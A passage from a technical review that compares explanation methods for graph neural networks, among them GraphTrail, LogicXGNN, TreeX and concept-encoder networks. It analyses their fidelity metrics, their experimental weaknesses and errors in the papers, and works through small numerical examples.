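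An exact calculation would have to evaluate every subset of trees, so GraphTrail estimates the values from a sample of subsets. Each subset takes little time to evaluate because the node vectors never change, so the network does not have to pass messages again. If tree A occurs six times in a graph and has the vector (1, 0), and tree B occurs twice and has the vector (0, 3), sum pooling gives (6, 6) for the two trees together and (6, 0) for A alone.

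Because $V$ uses the true class, a tree that regularly leads the network to a wrong answer has a low or negative value, so GraphTrail is likely to discard it. But a user who wants to find the network's errors would need to see those trees.

GraphTrail keeps the $k$ trees with the highest values, and raises $k$ until the accuracy stops improving. On most of the datasets this happened at about 50 trees. An evolutionary search then looks for a formula for each class. It starts with random formulas, repeatedly changes or recombines the best ones, and tries to minimise

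$$\text{disagreements with the GNN} + \alpha\times\text{number of symbols}$$

The formulas can contain AND, OR, NOT and XOR ("exactly one of the two"). With $\alpha=1$, the formula "(A AND B) OR C" with three disagreements scores 3 + 5 = 8, and "A OR C" with four disagreements scores 4 + 3 = 7. The search therefore ranks the shorter formula higher.

Most people can't read a computation tree, so GraphTrail's last step replaces each tree in the formula with the neighbourhood that most often produces it. Armgaan and colleagues acknowledge that this choice is partly arbitrary, since different neighbourhoods can produce the same tree. For example, a node in a triangle and a node in a six-node ring have the same tree if all the nodes have identical features, and GraphTrail shows whichever structure is more common.

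### How well the formulas matched the network

Armgaan and colleagues measured the fidelity of the formulas to the GNN on test graphs. NCI1 is a collection of molecules labelled by their activity against cancer.

| Dataset | GraphTrail | GraphTrail with random trees | GLGExplainer | GLGExplainer, judged by its drawings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAMultiShapes | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.00 |
| MUTAG | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.61 |
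| Mutagenicity | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| NCI1 | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

The second column of scores shows that the Shapley ranking is useful. The formulas agreed with the true labels less often than with the network (0.83, 0.72, 0.65 and 0.67), which is some evidence that they describe the network and not just the task.

GraphTrail's fidelity of 1.00 for a graph attention network on BAMultiShapes means little, because the network was right for only half of the graphs. All the nodes in this dataset have the same features, so a network that takes weighted averages can't tell them apart. It probably gave every graph the same answer, in which case a constant formula would have perfect fidelity.

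GLGExplainer did much worse here than in its original evaluation, where its fidelity was 0.96 on BAMultiShapes and 0.81 on Mutagenicity. This may be partly because Armgaan and colleagues were explaining different networks. They also found that the PGExplainer code for Mutagenicity used only training graphs that contained an NO₂ or NH₂ group. With all the training graphs, the explanations were more varied and fidelity fell. *LogicXGNN* reports similar results, 57.5% and 62.2%, from a separate attempt. Azzolin and colleagues advised on that attempt and said that they had also found it hard to reproduce their own results consistently.

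Armgaan and colleagues count six of the eight known toxic groups in GraphTrail's drawings for Mutagenicity, although two of the six are only possible extensions of fragments in the formula. According to *LogicXGNN*, they had redrawn the fragments by hand to remove chemical errors, so the drawings are weaker evidence of agreement with chemistry than the count suggests.

### How LogicXGNN forms its groups

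*LogicXGNN*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, also groups nodes, but it uses the shape of the neighbourhood instead of the computation tree. It proceeds as follows:

1. Take the $L$-hop neighbourhood of each node, ignore the features and compute a hash, a short code that is the same for neighbourhoods of the same shape.
2. Train a decision tree to predict the GNN's answers from its vectors for whole graphs. The tree picks out a few positions in the vector and a threshold for each.
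3. Apply these thresholds to the vector of every node. If the tree uses positions 4 and 9, for example, each node gets a pattern such as (1, 0), meaning that it reaches the first threshold but not the second.
4. Put two nodes in the same group if they have the same hash and the same pattern. Each group is called a predicate, and it is true of a graph that contains at least one such node.
5. Record which predicates are true of each training graph, and train a second decision tree to predict the class from them. Each path through this tree is a rule.
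6. Describe each predicate in terms of the input features, with a third decision tree if several predicates have the same shape.

To compare the features of different neighbourhoods in the last step, LogicXGNN sorts the nodes of a shape into orbits, which are sets of nodes that can be swapped without changing the shape. In a one-hop neighbourhood with three outer nodes that are not linked to each other, the centre is one orbit and the outer nodes are another. For the nitrogen of a nitro group, the feature list would start with "nitrogen" for the centre, then "two oxygens, one carbon" for the outer nodes. A decision tree could then learn a description such as "the centre is nitrogen and at least two outer atoms are oxygen".

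The real descriptions can be harder to interpret. One predicate for BBBP, the blood–brain barrier dataset, holds in either of two cases. In the first, the atom at a certain position is oxygen and at least one of four bonds joins carbon to oxygen. In the second, that atom is not oxygen, at least two of the four bonds join carbon to oxygen, and none joins carbon to nitrogen. A chemist can check whether any molecule satisfies this predicate, but the pattern it describes has no obvious name.

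Step 3 loses some information. The thresholds come from the average over a graph's nodes, but the rules use only whether a pattern occurs, not how often. Suppose the threshold is 0.18. A graph with one node at 0.9 and nineteen at 0.1 has an average of 0.14, and a graph with ten of each has an average of 0.5, so the first decision tree separates them. But if the nodes in both graphs have the same shapes, the same predicates are true of both, and no rule can tell the graphs apart.

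Step 5 uses only the training graphs that the GNN classified correctly. As with the early version of GLGExplainer, the rules are learned without examples of the network's mistakes, even though reproducing those mistakes counts towards the final score.

### Five graphs and one rule

*LogicXGNN* illustrates the method with five small graphs in two classes. Every node has a degree and a type, A or B. A one-layer GNN gives each node a vector of two numbers and classifies all five graphs correctly.

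The first decision tree splits on only one of the two numbers, at a threshold of 0.18. Combining this split with the shapes of the one-hop neighbourhoods gives six predicates. The first graph contains nodes that match predicates 1, 2 and 4, so its row in the record is (1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0).

The second tree finds that predicate 3 alone separates the classes. It is true of every graph in class 1 and of none in class 0. No other predicate has the same shape, a node with two neighbours, so the description doesn't have to mention any features:

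$$\exists v:\ \mathrm{degree}(v)=2\ \Rightarrow\ \text{class 1},\qquad \forall v:\ \mathrm{degree}(v)\neq 2\ \Rightarrow\ \text{class 0}$$

In words, a graph belongs to class 1 if some node has degree 2, and to class 0 otherwise.

The third tree distinguishes predicates 1 and 2, which both describe a node with a single neighbour. The central node has type A in one and type B in the other. The final rule uses neither predicate. With six predicates and only five graphs, it is easy to find a short rule that fits, so the example shows how the procedure works but not that it works well.

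### Symbols and drawings

The main criticism in *LogicXGNN* is that earlier methods don't test the explanation the user sees. GLGExplainer and GraphTrail measure how often a formula over internal concepts matches the network's predictions, but the user sees the formula with a drawing in place of each concept, and the drawing may represent the concept badly.

Suppose a concept covers 100 mutagenic molecules, and the formula classifies any molecule with this concept as mutagenic. If only 20 of the 100 contain the fragment in the drawing, a reader who looks for that fragment will recognise only those 20, although the formula classifies all 100 correctly. GLGExplainer's "Others" group has this problem because it contains many different fragments.

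GraphTrail's code also has an error that can mislabel the atoms in its drawings. It assigns chemical elements to the drawn nodes by list position, but the elements and the nodes may be listed in different orders. As a result, a drawing can show a hydrogen atom as part of a ring, which is chemically impossible. A comment in the code marks the assumption of matching order as incorrect, and Armgaan and colleagues confirmed the error when asked. They replied, correctly, that it doesn't affect fidelity, which they compute from the trees, but this also confirms that their fidelity score doesn't measure the quality of the drawings.

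Armgaan and colleagues had already made this kind of check on GLGExplainer (last column of the earlier table). When they counted a concept as present only if the graph contained the drawn subgraph, GLGExplainer's fidelity on BAMultiShapes fell from 0.48 to 0.00. They did not report the same check for GraphTrail.

### Data-grounded fidelity

*LogicXGNN* turns this check into a measure called data-grounded fidelity. For each test graph, a program looks for the subgraphs in the rules and works out which class rules are true. The explanation gives an answer $r(G)$ only if exactly one class rule is true. If no rule is true, or more than one, the graph counts as an error. The score is

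$$\mathrm{Fid}_D=\frac{\sum_G w_{M(G)}\,\mathbb{1}[r(G)=M(G)]}{\sum_G w_{M(G)}}$$

where $M(G)$ is the network's prediction and the weights $w$ give graphs from the rarer class more influence. The table compares this score with fidelity measured on the internal concepts. All values are percentages and averages over three runs.

| Dataset | GLGExplainer, concepts | GLGExplainer, $\mathrm{Fid}_D$ | GraphTrail, concepts | GraphTrail, $\mathrm{Fid}_D$ | LogicXGNN, $\mathrm{Fid}_D$ |
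|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAMultiShapes | 57.5 | 31.1 | 84.7 | 79.8 | 82.7 |
| BBBP | 52.5 | no rules | 97.2 | 50.0 | 85.3 |
| Mutagenicity | 62.2 | 39.0 | 73.9 | 65.9 | 81.4 |
| NCI1 | 58.1 | 9.6 | 68.7 | 60.0 | 73.8 |
| IMDB-BINARY | 53.5 | 0.0 | 66.7 | 35.4 | 74.2 |

LogicXGNN leads the better of the two earlier methods by an average of 21 percentage points. Its lead on BAMultiShapes is only 2.9 points, less than the variation between GraphTrail's runs.

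GraphTrail scored 50.0% on BBBP, which it can do with a rule that is never true. It writes a rule for only one class and assigns every graph that doesn't satisfy it to the other class. Suppose the network puts 300 test graphs in class 1 and 100 in class 0, and the rule for class 1 requires a fragment that no molecule contains. GraphTrail then assigns all 400 graphs to class 0, which is right for the 100 in class 0 and wrong for the 300 in class 1. If each class has the same total weight, the score is (1 + 0)/2 = 50%, whereas an unweighted count would give 25%. This explains why GraphTrail scored exactly 50.00% in all three runs.

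GLGExplainer gets no such benefit because it produces a separate rule for each class, and a graph that satisfies both rules or neither counts as an error. Its score of 0.0% on IMDB-BINARY almost certainly means that no graph satisfied exactly one rule, not that the rules picked the wrong class every time. Assigning the undecided graphs to one class would have raised the score to about 50%. Penalising rules that give no answer is reasonable, but separate figures for wrong and undecided graphs would be more informative.

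The weighting may also exaggerate the gap between the concept and drawing scores. Fidelity normally weights all graphs equally, but *LogicXGNN* does not specify whether the concept scores do. If the concept scores weight graphs equally, part of GraphTrail's fall from 97.2% to 50.0% on BBBP comes from the change in weights.

### Coverage, validity, stability and run time

*LogicXGNN* adds three other measures. Coverage is the share of a class for which the rules still give the correct answer after the removal of all subgraphs that do not occur in the data. Validity is the share of the drawn subgraphs that do occur in the data. Stability compares three runs with different random starting points:

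$$\text{stability}=\frac{\text{number of subgraphs found in all three runs}}{\text{largest number found in any one run}}$$

If the runs return five, six and six subgraphs and have four in common, stability is 4/6 = 66.7%.

| Measure | Dataset | GLGExplainer | GraphTrail | LogicXGNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage, class 0 / class 1 | Mutagenicity | 6.1% / 75.0% | 0.0% / 78.5% | 80.1% / 82.6% |
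| Coverage, class 0 / class 1 | BBBP | no rules | 0.0% / 0.0% | 47.9% / 98.2% |
| Validity | Mutagenicity | 100% | 61.9% | 100% |
| Validity | BBBP | no rules | 0.0% | 100% |
| Stability | Mutagenicity | 40.0% | 37.5% | 66.7% |
| Stability | BBBP | no rules | 20.0% | 60.0% |
| Run time in seconds | Mutagenicity | 730 | 20,050 | 610 |
| Run time in seconds | BBBP | 360 | 5,650 | 140 |

LogicXGNN copies its drawings from the training graphs, so its validity is 100% by design. The measure detects errors like the one in GraphTrail's code, but a perfect score does not show that the fragments matter to the network. The LogicXGNN paper is inconsistent about GraphTrail's validity on Mutagenicity. Its introduction says that none of the fragments are chemically valid, but its results table gives 61.9%.

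LogicXGNN's coverage on BBBP is also hard to reconcile with its fidelity. All its fragments are valid, so coverage should measure how often the rules are right in each class. Coverage averages 73.0% across the two classes, well below the 85.3% in the fidelity table, whereas the two figures match on Mutagenicity. The gap may arise because coverage uses the true labels and fidelity uses the network's predictions. Another possible cause is that the BBBP fidelity score does not weight the classes equally, in which case it would not be comparable with GraphTrail's 50.0%.

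Even for LogicXGNN, at least a third of the subgraphs did not appear in all three runs. The method involves no randomness, but each run trained a new GNN, and different networks may rely on different structures. An explainer that described each network perfectly could therefore score below 100%. Running the other methods several times on the same trained network could show how much of their variation comes from their own randomness and how much from retraining.

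The paper claims that LogicXGNN is 10 to 100 times faster than existing methods. This is roughly right for GraphTrail, which took 33 to 127 times as long on the five datasets. But GLGExplainer took only 1.2 to 17 times as long, with little difference on Mutagenicity.

LogicXGNN was also the only one of the three to finish within 12 hours on three much larger social network datasets of up to 203,000 graphs each. Its fidelity was 87.4% on Reddit discussions and 65.0% on groups of GitHub developers. For Twitch users, the main table reports 59.7%, but the three runs listed in the appendix average 56.8%. Both figures are only slightly above the 50% that a constant answer gets when the classes are weighted equally.

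### An uneven contest

The criticism of the earlier methods is sound, and Armgaan and colleagues' check on GLGExplainer independently supports it. The ranking of the three methods is less certain because the researchers who proposed the measure also built the method that scores highest on it, and several of their choices favour that method.

Most importantly, *LogicXGNN* didn't test all the explanations in the same way. For GLGExplainer and GraphTrail, a concept counts as present only if the graph contains the one subgraph in the drawing. A LogicXGNN predicate also counts as present if a neighbourhood has the right shape and satisfies the description from the third decision tree, which may cover many different subgraphs. *LogicXGNN* presents these general descriptions as an advantage of the method, and they are, but not for a user who looks only at the drawings. Scoring LogicXGNN by its drawings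 alone would show how much of its lead comes from the descriptions.

The comparison also tests GraphTrail with its programming error uncorrected. GraphTrail's fidelity on the internal concepts was higher than LogicXGNN's data-grounded score on both BAMultiShapes and BBBP. A corrected version that accepted every neighbourhood with the right tree, instead of only the most common one, might keep much of that fidelity.

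LogicXGNN reports the best results from several depths of the second decision tree and does not mention separate data for choosing the depth. If the researchers chose it using the test graphs, the scores are somewhat too high.

Like GraphTrail, LogicXGNN has perfect scores that mean little. It scored 100% on BAMultiShapes for two networks that were only 47.5% accurate and probably gave nearly every graph the same answer, so the scores reflect the networks more than the explainer.

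### One house, many predicates

Exact matching makes the groups uniform, but it can split one concept into many groups. Suppose two identical houses are attached to different nodes in the base graph, one with four neighbours and the other with five. A two-hop neighbourhood that includes those neighbours has a different shape in each case, so LogicXGNN assigns the nodes at the centres to different predicates. GraphTrail has the same problem, since one extra neighbour also changes the computation tree.

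The published rules suggest that this happens often. One predicate for BAMultiShapes is numbered 4,495, so there must be about that many or more. The 800 training graphs have roughly 32,000 nodes, so each predicate covers an average of about seven nodes or fewer. With k-means, a user would choose a small number of groups, but here the second decision tree has to pick a few useful ones out of thousands.

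*LogicXGNN* nevertheless claims that its rules recover the logic behind BAMultiShapes, where a graph belongs to class 1 if it has exactly two of the three motifs. As evidence, it equates the clause "$p_{280}$ AND $p_{113}$" with "wheel and grid". But the published rule for class 1 contains this clause twice, once with $p_{113}$ and once with NOT $p_{113}$, and the remaining conditions are the same:

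$$(p_{280}\land\neg p_{204}\land\neg p_{698}\land\neg p_{1817}\land p_{113})\ \lor\ (p_{280}\land\neg p_{204}\land\neg p_{698}\land\neg p_{1817}\land\neg p_{113})$$

The two clauses together are true whether or not $p_{113}$ holds, so the second motif makes no difference. The evidence is better for another pair, house and wheel, where the class depends on both predicates. The paper says that a deeper tree recovers the complete rule but does not include that tree.

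The hash can also distinguish nodes that the network cannot. For example, it separates a node in a triangle from a node in a six-node ring, even if their features are the same. A message-passing network must give the same output for a graph of two separate triangles as for the ring, so a rule that put these graphs in different classes would be wrong about the network's output for at least one of them.

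The extra distinctions are an advantage for a model that makes its own predictions. In *Beyond Message Passing*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use hashes and orbits to build SymGraph, a classifier that needs no neural network. SymGraph also counts how often each predicate occurs, so it can express rules such as "at least two rings". This removes the limitation in the example with averages of 0.14 and 0.5. Geng and colleagues, who include several of the researchers behind LogicXGNN, now write that post hoc explanations "inherently lack faithfulness". SymGraph avoids that problem because its rules are the model, but it can't explain an already trained GNN.

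### Rebuilding the network's scores from rules

A rule may predict the right class without reflecting how confident the network is. In *Model-Level GNN Explanations via Rule-to-Graph Readout for Logit Reconstruction*, Lu, Mills and colleagues (2026) therefore try to reproduce the network's logits, the raw class scores that it converts into probabilities. Their method, TreeX, leaves the message-passing layers and the final classifier unchanged but replaces the pooling step between them with a sum over rules.

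TreeX forms its concepts by running k-means twice. It first clusters the node vectors within each graph and gives each cluster a subgraph, made up of the edges that the neighbourhoods of several members share. It then clusters the average vectors of these clusters across the whole training set. Each resulting group is a concept, which TreeX represents with a typical subgraph.

A rule combines statements about which concepts are present or absent, and it has a vector $e_r$ that TreeX computes from the vectors of those concepts. For an absent concept, it reverses the sign of the vector. The reconstructed scores for a graph are

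$$\hat{o}_G=\phi\Big(\sum_r w_r\, z_r(G)\, e_r\Big)$$

where $\phi$ is the network's own final classifier, $z_r(G)$ is the degree to which rule $r$ applies to the graph, and $w_r$ is a weight. Training adjusts the weights to bring $\hat{o}_G$ close to the network's real scores.

Suppose two rules fully apply to a molecule. One has the vector (1, 0) and a weight of 2, and the other has the vector (0, 1) and a weight of 1, so their weighted sum is (2, 1). Suppose also that the classifier subtracts the second number from the first and classifies the molecule as mutagenic if the result is positive. The result here is 1, so the molecule is classified as mutagenic. Without the first rule, the result would be −1 and the classification would change.

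Lu and colleagues removed rules in this way on test graphs and found that the most important ones supported the predicted class and lowered the scores of other classes. They conclude that the rules are functional units. However, they removed the rules from the reconstruction, not from the original network, which has no such rules. The result therefore applies to the original network only to the extent that the reconstruction is accurate.

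Lu and colleagues measured how closely the class probabilities from the rules matched the network's own. For example, if the network gives 0.9 and 0.1 and the rules give 0.7 and 0.3, the agreement is 0.8. Average agreement was 97.2% on BA2Motifs, but only 80.0% on BAMultiShapes, 79.3% on Mutagenicity and 75.5% on NCI1. On Mutagenicity, a simpler version of the rules did slightly better than the full method, at 82.1%.

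They also compared how often each method predicted the same class as the network:

| Dataset | LogicXGNN | TreeX | Run time, LogicXGNN | Run time, TreeX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAMultiShapes | 82.7% | 89.0% | 20 s | 10 s |
| Mutagenicity | 81.4% | 80.4% | 610 s | 30 s |
| NCI1 | 73.8% | 74.2% | 440 s | 30 s |

Lu and colleagues copied LogicXGNN's figures from the original paper, so this is not an independent test of it. They treat their own score as equivalent to data-grounded fidelity, but it gives every graph the same weight and does not require the typical subgraph to occur in the graph. A concept counts as present if a cluster of node vectors is close enough to the concept's centre, so TreeX's score is open to the same objection that *LogicXGNN* raised against GLGExplainer. TreeX reduces the problem for single predictions, because it can mark the edges in the graph that activated a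 concept. Testing its general explanations as well would require scoring its typical subgraphs by data-grounded fidelity, on the same trained networks as the other methods.

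## Networks trained to form their own concepts

Most of the methods so far are applied to a network after training, and the groups they find may not be ones the network uses. The alternative is to build the grouping into the network, so that it has to use the concepts to make its predictions. Like SymGraph and the contrastive method, this approach does not explain a GNN that is already in use.

### From activations to codes

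In *Encoding Concepts in Graph Neural Networks*, Magister and colleagues add a concept encoder module after the last message-passing layer of a GNN and call the result a concept graph network. The module turns each node's activation vector into a code of zeros and ones, and nodes with the same code form a concept.

Let $h_{iu}$ be the number at position $u$ of node $i$'s vector, which has $m$ positions. The module applies a softmax, which makes the numbers positive and gives them a sum of 1. It then divides them by the largest and cuts them at 0.5:

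$$\tilde q_{iu}=\frac{e^{h_{iu}}}{\sum_{w=1}^{m}e^{h_{iw}}},\qquad q_{iu}=\frac{\tilde q_{iu}}{\max_w \tilde q_{iw}},\qquad r_{iu}=\mathbb{1}[q_{iu}\ge 0.5]$$

A node with the vector (−1.2, 2.3) has softmax values of 0.03 and 0.97. Dividing both by 0.97 gives (0.03, 1), so its code is (0, 1). A node with the vector (2.2, 1.8) has softmax values of 0.60 and 0.40. Dividing both by 0.60 gives (1, 0.67), so its code is (1, 1). A position gets a 1 whenever its activation is within about 0.69 of the node's largest.

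The paper uses the same two vectors but skips the division, which gives the second node the code (1, 0). Softmax values add up to 1, so without the division at most one of them can exceed 0.5. The division therefore increases the number of possible codes for ten positions from 11 to about a thousand.

Unlike GCExplainer, the module does not require the user to choose $k$, because the number of concepts is the number of different codes that occur after training. The user sets only an upper limit through $m$, but this limit still needs some care. For Mutagenicity and REDDIT-BINARY, Magister and colleagues saw many very small clusters, so they reduced the code to 10 positions, although the other layers had 40.

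The final classifier is a Logic Explained Network, as in GLGExplainer, which gives a short formula for each class. In BA-Shapes, a node belongs to the middle of a house if it has the concept "middle node on the near side" or the concept "middle node on the far side". As with GCExplainer, the concepts still start out unnamed, and people name them after looking at drawings of the nodes.

The classifier takes the values $q$ as input, not the codes $r$. Two nodes with values of (1, 0.55) and (1, 0.95) have the same code, but a classifier with a boundary at 0.7 on the second value would give them different labels. Members of one concept can therefore get different predictions that the concept doesn't explain. GLGExplainer prevents this by rounding the assignments before passing them to its logic network.

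### Accuracy, completeness and purity

Magister and colleagues trained concept graph networks and ordinary GNNs of the same size on GCExplainer's seven datasets. The concept graph networks showed no significant loss of accuracy on any dataset and a gain of about 8% on Tree-Cycles. Of the networks in this section that learn their own groups, this is the only one that its researchers compared with an ordinary GNN.

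In *Concept Distillation in Graph Neural Networks*, the published version of the work, Magister, Barbiero and colleagues (2023) report that completeness was 4.8% higher on average than with GCExplainer and that purity scores were 36.5% lower. Purity scores are edit distances, so lower is better.

Both comparisons somewhat favour the new network. To measure completeness, the decision tree is given the new network's concept encoding, a list of 10 or 20 numbers, but only the cluster number for GCExplainer. If the encoding is the vector $q$, the tree can also use differences between nodes of the same concept.

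For purity, the 2022 paper reports the lowest edit distance among the concepts, to compare each method's best ones. It also leaves out neighbourhoods with more than 10 to 13 nodes. A method that returns more concepts has more chances of finding one with a distance near 0, and the concept encoder often returns many. The near-zero scores on the artificial datasets therefore show only that each network has at least one uniform concept, not that its concepts are uniform in general.

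The rare concepts have a similar weakness, because some are clusters with only one member. Examples are the house attached to the base by its roof, which GCExplainer missed, and one of the concepts shown for Mutagenicity. A single node can alert readers to an unusual structure, but they can't tell from it what a group has in common.

To classify whole graphs, the network averages $q$ over the nodes, which loses information. Suppose one graph has two nodes with the codes (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another has two nodes with the codes (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1). The graphs share no node concept, yet both averages are (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). *SHARCS* (2023), which adapts the module for data that combine graphs with other inputs, points out this problem. It uses a different softmax to pick out a concept for each node and sums the results instead of averaging them, so the graph's vector depends on how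 often each concept occurs.

### Correcting a concept by hand

A network that predicts from concepts also lets a person change a concept and see the effect on the prediction. Suppose most nodes with the code (0, 1) lie in grids and most with (1, 1) lie in cycles. If a node in a cycle has the values (0.21, 0.93), the network treats it as a grid node. Someone who looks at its neighbourhood can replace the values with (1, 1) and rerun only the final classifier.

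With such corrections, accuracy rose to 100% on BA-Grid and BA-Shapes. Magister and colleagues report that it rose to over 98% on the artificial datasets, though the increase was slower on BA-Community. On the two real datasets, accuracy rose by up to about 10% with fewer than ten interventions.

To produce the gain on real data, each intervention must have changed many graphs at once, perhaps all the members of a concept, unless the test set was tiny. Correcting ten graphs adds ten percentage points only if the test set has 100 graphs, and Mutagenicity has 4,337 molecules. The paper doesn't describe how one intervention changes many graphs.

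The example also begins with a node that the network is known to have misclassified. In practice, nobody would know which nodes to inspect, and a person who can see that a node lies in a cycle has little need for the network's prediction. The corrections are more useful as evidence about the model, because if changing a concept changes the prediction in the expected way, the classifier uses that concept.

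### Concepts for subgraphs and whole graphs

Two papers from April 2026 extend the concept encoder. *Subgraph Concept Networks*, by Magister and colleagues, deals with the loss of information in pooling. Instead of averaging all the nodes at once, the network divides each graph into $K$ overlapping parts and forms concepts at three levels:

1. Message passing and the concept encoder give every node a first set of concept values.
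2. Another softmax divides each node's membership among the $K$ subgraphs. A node might belong 90% to one and 10% to another.
3. The network processes the graph $K$ more times, with separate layers for each subgraph. It scales each node by its membership and weakens edges between nodes that belong to different subgraphs. This gives a second set of node concepts.
4. A weighted average over the nodes, followed by the concept encoder, gives one concept for each subgraph.
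5. A small network turns each subgraph's concept into an importance score between 0 and 1. The list of $K$ scores goes through the concept encoder once more to give the graph's concept, from which a simple classifier predicts the class.

In step 3, the network weights each edge by multiplying the memberships of its two ends in each subgraph and adding up the products. If both ends belong 90% to the first of two subgraphs, the edge keeps a weight of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If one end belongs 90% to the first and the other 90% to the second, the weight is 0.18.

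Four extra terms in the training objective encourage clear memberships, connected subgraphs, the use of all $K$ subgraphs, and similar assignments for similar nodes in different graphs. The last term is needed because the classifier takes the scores in a fixed order. If the grid were subgraph 1 in one graph and subgraph 2 in the next, the same list of scores would mean different things.

The tests used six datasets. In Grid, half the graphs contain a grid. In Grid-House, graphs in the positive class contain a grid or a house but not both. In STARS, the network has to count attached stars (one, two, or more), and in House-Colour, the class depends on the colour of a house. The table gives the network's accuracy and the completeness at each level, in percent.

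| Dataset | Accuracy | Node concepts, first set | Node concepts, second set | Subgraph concepts | Subgraph concepts and importance scores | Graph concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 99.4 | 54.1 | 76.0 | 61.6 | 97.6 | 93.6 |
| Grid-House | 89.5 | 51.7 | 55.0 | 57.4 | 82.3 | 69.8 |
| STARS | 99.1 | 35.0 | 61.5 | 76.5 | 98.1 | 89.1 |
| House-Colour | 99.6 | 53.8 | 78.0 | 50.4 | 98.3 | 97.9 |
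| Mutagenicity | 80.5 | 60.4 | 59.4 | 56.6 | 76.7 | 72.8 |
| REDDIT-BINARY | 91.2 | 61.9 | 70.2 | 59.4 | 88.6 | 86.5 |

Magister and colleagues call the node concepts "comprehensive but not complete", and correctly explain that a single node can't predict the class of a whole graph. Suppose one graph has 20 base nodes and another has 20 base nodes and a nine-node grid. Even if the concepts separate grid nodes from base nodes perfectly, the decision tree can only guess the class for the 40 base nodes. It gets the nine grid nodes and half the base nodes right, which is 29 of 49, or 59%. Low scores at the node level are therefore little evidence about the quality of the concepts.

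They also conclude that the subgraph concepts are complete, but the table doesn't support this. Without the importance scores, the subgraph concepts of all the graph's parts together predict the class only slightly better than chance on most of the two-class datasets. The large improvement comes from adding the importance scores. The network makes its own prediction from these scores, so a decision tree given them should do well even if the subgraph concepts mean nothing.

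The new network's graph concepts were more complete on all six datasets than those of a concept graph network with plain averaging, whose completeness ranged from 41.5% to 84.0%. The new network therefore removes much of the weakness that makes node concepts hard to connect to the prediction for a graph.

The drawings are also better because they show the whole graph and colour each node by how strongly it belongs to the subgraph, so the reader can tell a motif from its background. In an example from Grid-House, one subgraph contains both the grid and the house, although they are not connected, and the other three divide up the base graph.

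Important subgraphs can have low importance scores. In an example from House-Colour, the green house that determines the class has the lowest score, 0.03. Training doesn't require important subgraphs to have high scores, and the classifier can learn to treat a value near 0 as the signal. The user also has to choose $K$, which ranged from 2 to 10 in the experiments, although the concept encoder had made a similar choice at another level less pressing. On real data, the subgraphs are less distinct. Nodes belonged to their subgraphs with an average strength of about 0.9 or more on the artificial datasets, but only 0.68 on Mutagenicity and 0.51 on REDDIT-BINARY.

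It is unclear how much the design reduces accuracy. One of the paper's stated questions is how the network compares with a standard GNN, but the experiments compare it only with other interpretable networks. On five datasets it was more accurate than the concept graph network with averaging, and on House-Colour the two were equal. The largest gain was on Grid-House (89.5% against 80.4%), where GIP, a network that compares parts of a graph with learned prototypes, reached 100%. On Mutagenicity the network's accuracy was 80.5%, compared with 87% and 86% for the ordinary networks that GCExplainer and GLGExplainer were used to explain. The training and test data may have differed, but the design could lower accuracy by several percentage points.

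### Passing messages between concepts

*Concept Graph Convolutions* (Magister and Liò, 2026) changes the message-passing layers so that nodes send each other their concept values and every layer produces a new set of concepts. In the networks described so far, concepts appear only after message passing, so those networks can't show how one concept arises from others.

Each node $i$ has an ordinary vector $u_i$ and a vector of concept values $q_i$. The layer mixes the two, multiplies them by a matrix $W$ of trainable weights, and adds up the results over the node $j$ and its neighbours:

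$$q_j' = \mathrm{encode}\Big(b+\sum_{i} w_{ij}\,\big[(1-\eta)\,u_i+\eta\, q_i\big]W\Big),\qquad w_{ij}=\frac{1-\gamma}{\sqrt{d_i d_j}}+\gamma\,\alpha_{ij}$$

Here "encode" is the softmax and division from the concept encoder, $b$ is a constant that the network learns, and $d_i$ is the number of edges at node $i$, including one from the node to itself. The attention score $\alpha_{ij}$ depends on the concepts of the two nodes. The network also learns $\eta$, which sets how much of the message comes from concepts, and $\gamma$, which sets how much the attention scores count compared with the graph's structure. A pure version of the layer leaves out $u_i$ and uses only concepts.

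| Dataset | Accuracy, mixed | Accuracy, pure | Accuracy, graph convolutional network | Completeness, mixed | Completeness, pure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes | 98.9 | 98.7 | 96.9 | 96.7 | 84.6 |
| BA-Community | 69.6 | 82.7 | 70.6 | 67.2 | 74.2 |
| Tree-Cycles | 97.7 | 97.0 | 84.6 | 92.3 | 95.7 |
| Tree-Grid | 99.4 | 99.2 | 86.0 | 93.9 | 96.9 |
| Grid-House | 55.4 | 55.5 | 63.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
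| Mutagenicity | 77.4 | 77.7 | 75.6 | 71.7 | 71.5 |
| REDDIT-BINARY | 87.6 | 84.8 | 73.0 | 84.5 | 80.9 |

Magister and Liò conclude that the new layers are as accurate as standard ones. But the graph convolutional network they use for comparison has a concept encoder added after its layers, which may have lowered its accuracy. GCExplainer's network classified at least 95% of the nodes in BA-Community correctly, while none of these models exceeds 83%. On Grid-House, both new versions are about as accurate as guessing. The mixed layer is slightly less accurate than the standard one on BA-Community and much less accurate on Grid-House, so the claim that it beats the standard layer on all the artificial datasets is wrong.

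For whole graphs, Magister and Liò improve the completeness measure. They count how many nodes in a graph have each concept and give the decision tree these counts, so the tree no longer has to predict a graph's class from one node. On Grid, the mixed layer's completeness was 99.1%. The subgraph network's node concepts had scored at most 76.0% there with the older measure, which probably caused much of that shortfall.

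The layer's main benefit is that one can follow concepts as they grow. In STARS, one concept in the first layer consists of nodes with exactly two neighbours. In the second layer, some of these nodes form a larger concept whose nodes all connect to the same two stars. On the node-classification datasets, completeness generally rises from layer to layer because later concepts draw on more of the graph.

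Later layers don't always give better concepts. In a three-layer network for Mutagenicity, Magister and Liò found a nitro concept in the second layer but not in the third. They suggest that the small group's signal is lost as each node takes in more of its surroundings. A user who looked only at the last layer, as GCExplainer recommends, would have missed the concept. Finding it in an earlier layer doesn't require a new kind of network, since k-means can group the vectors of any layer in an ordinary GNN.

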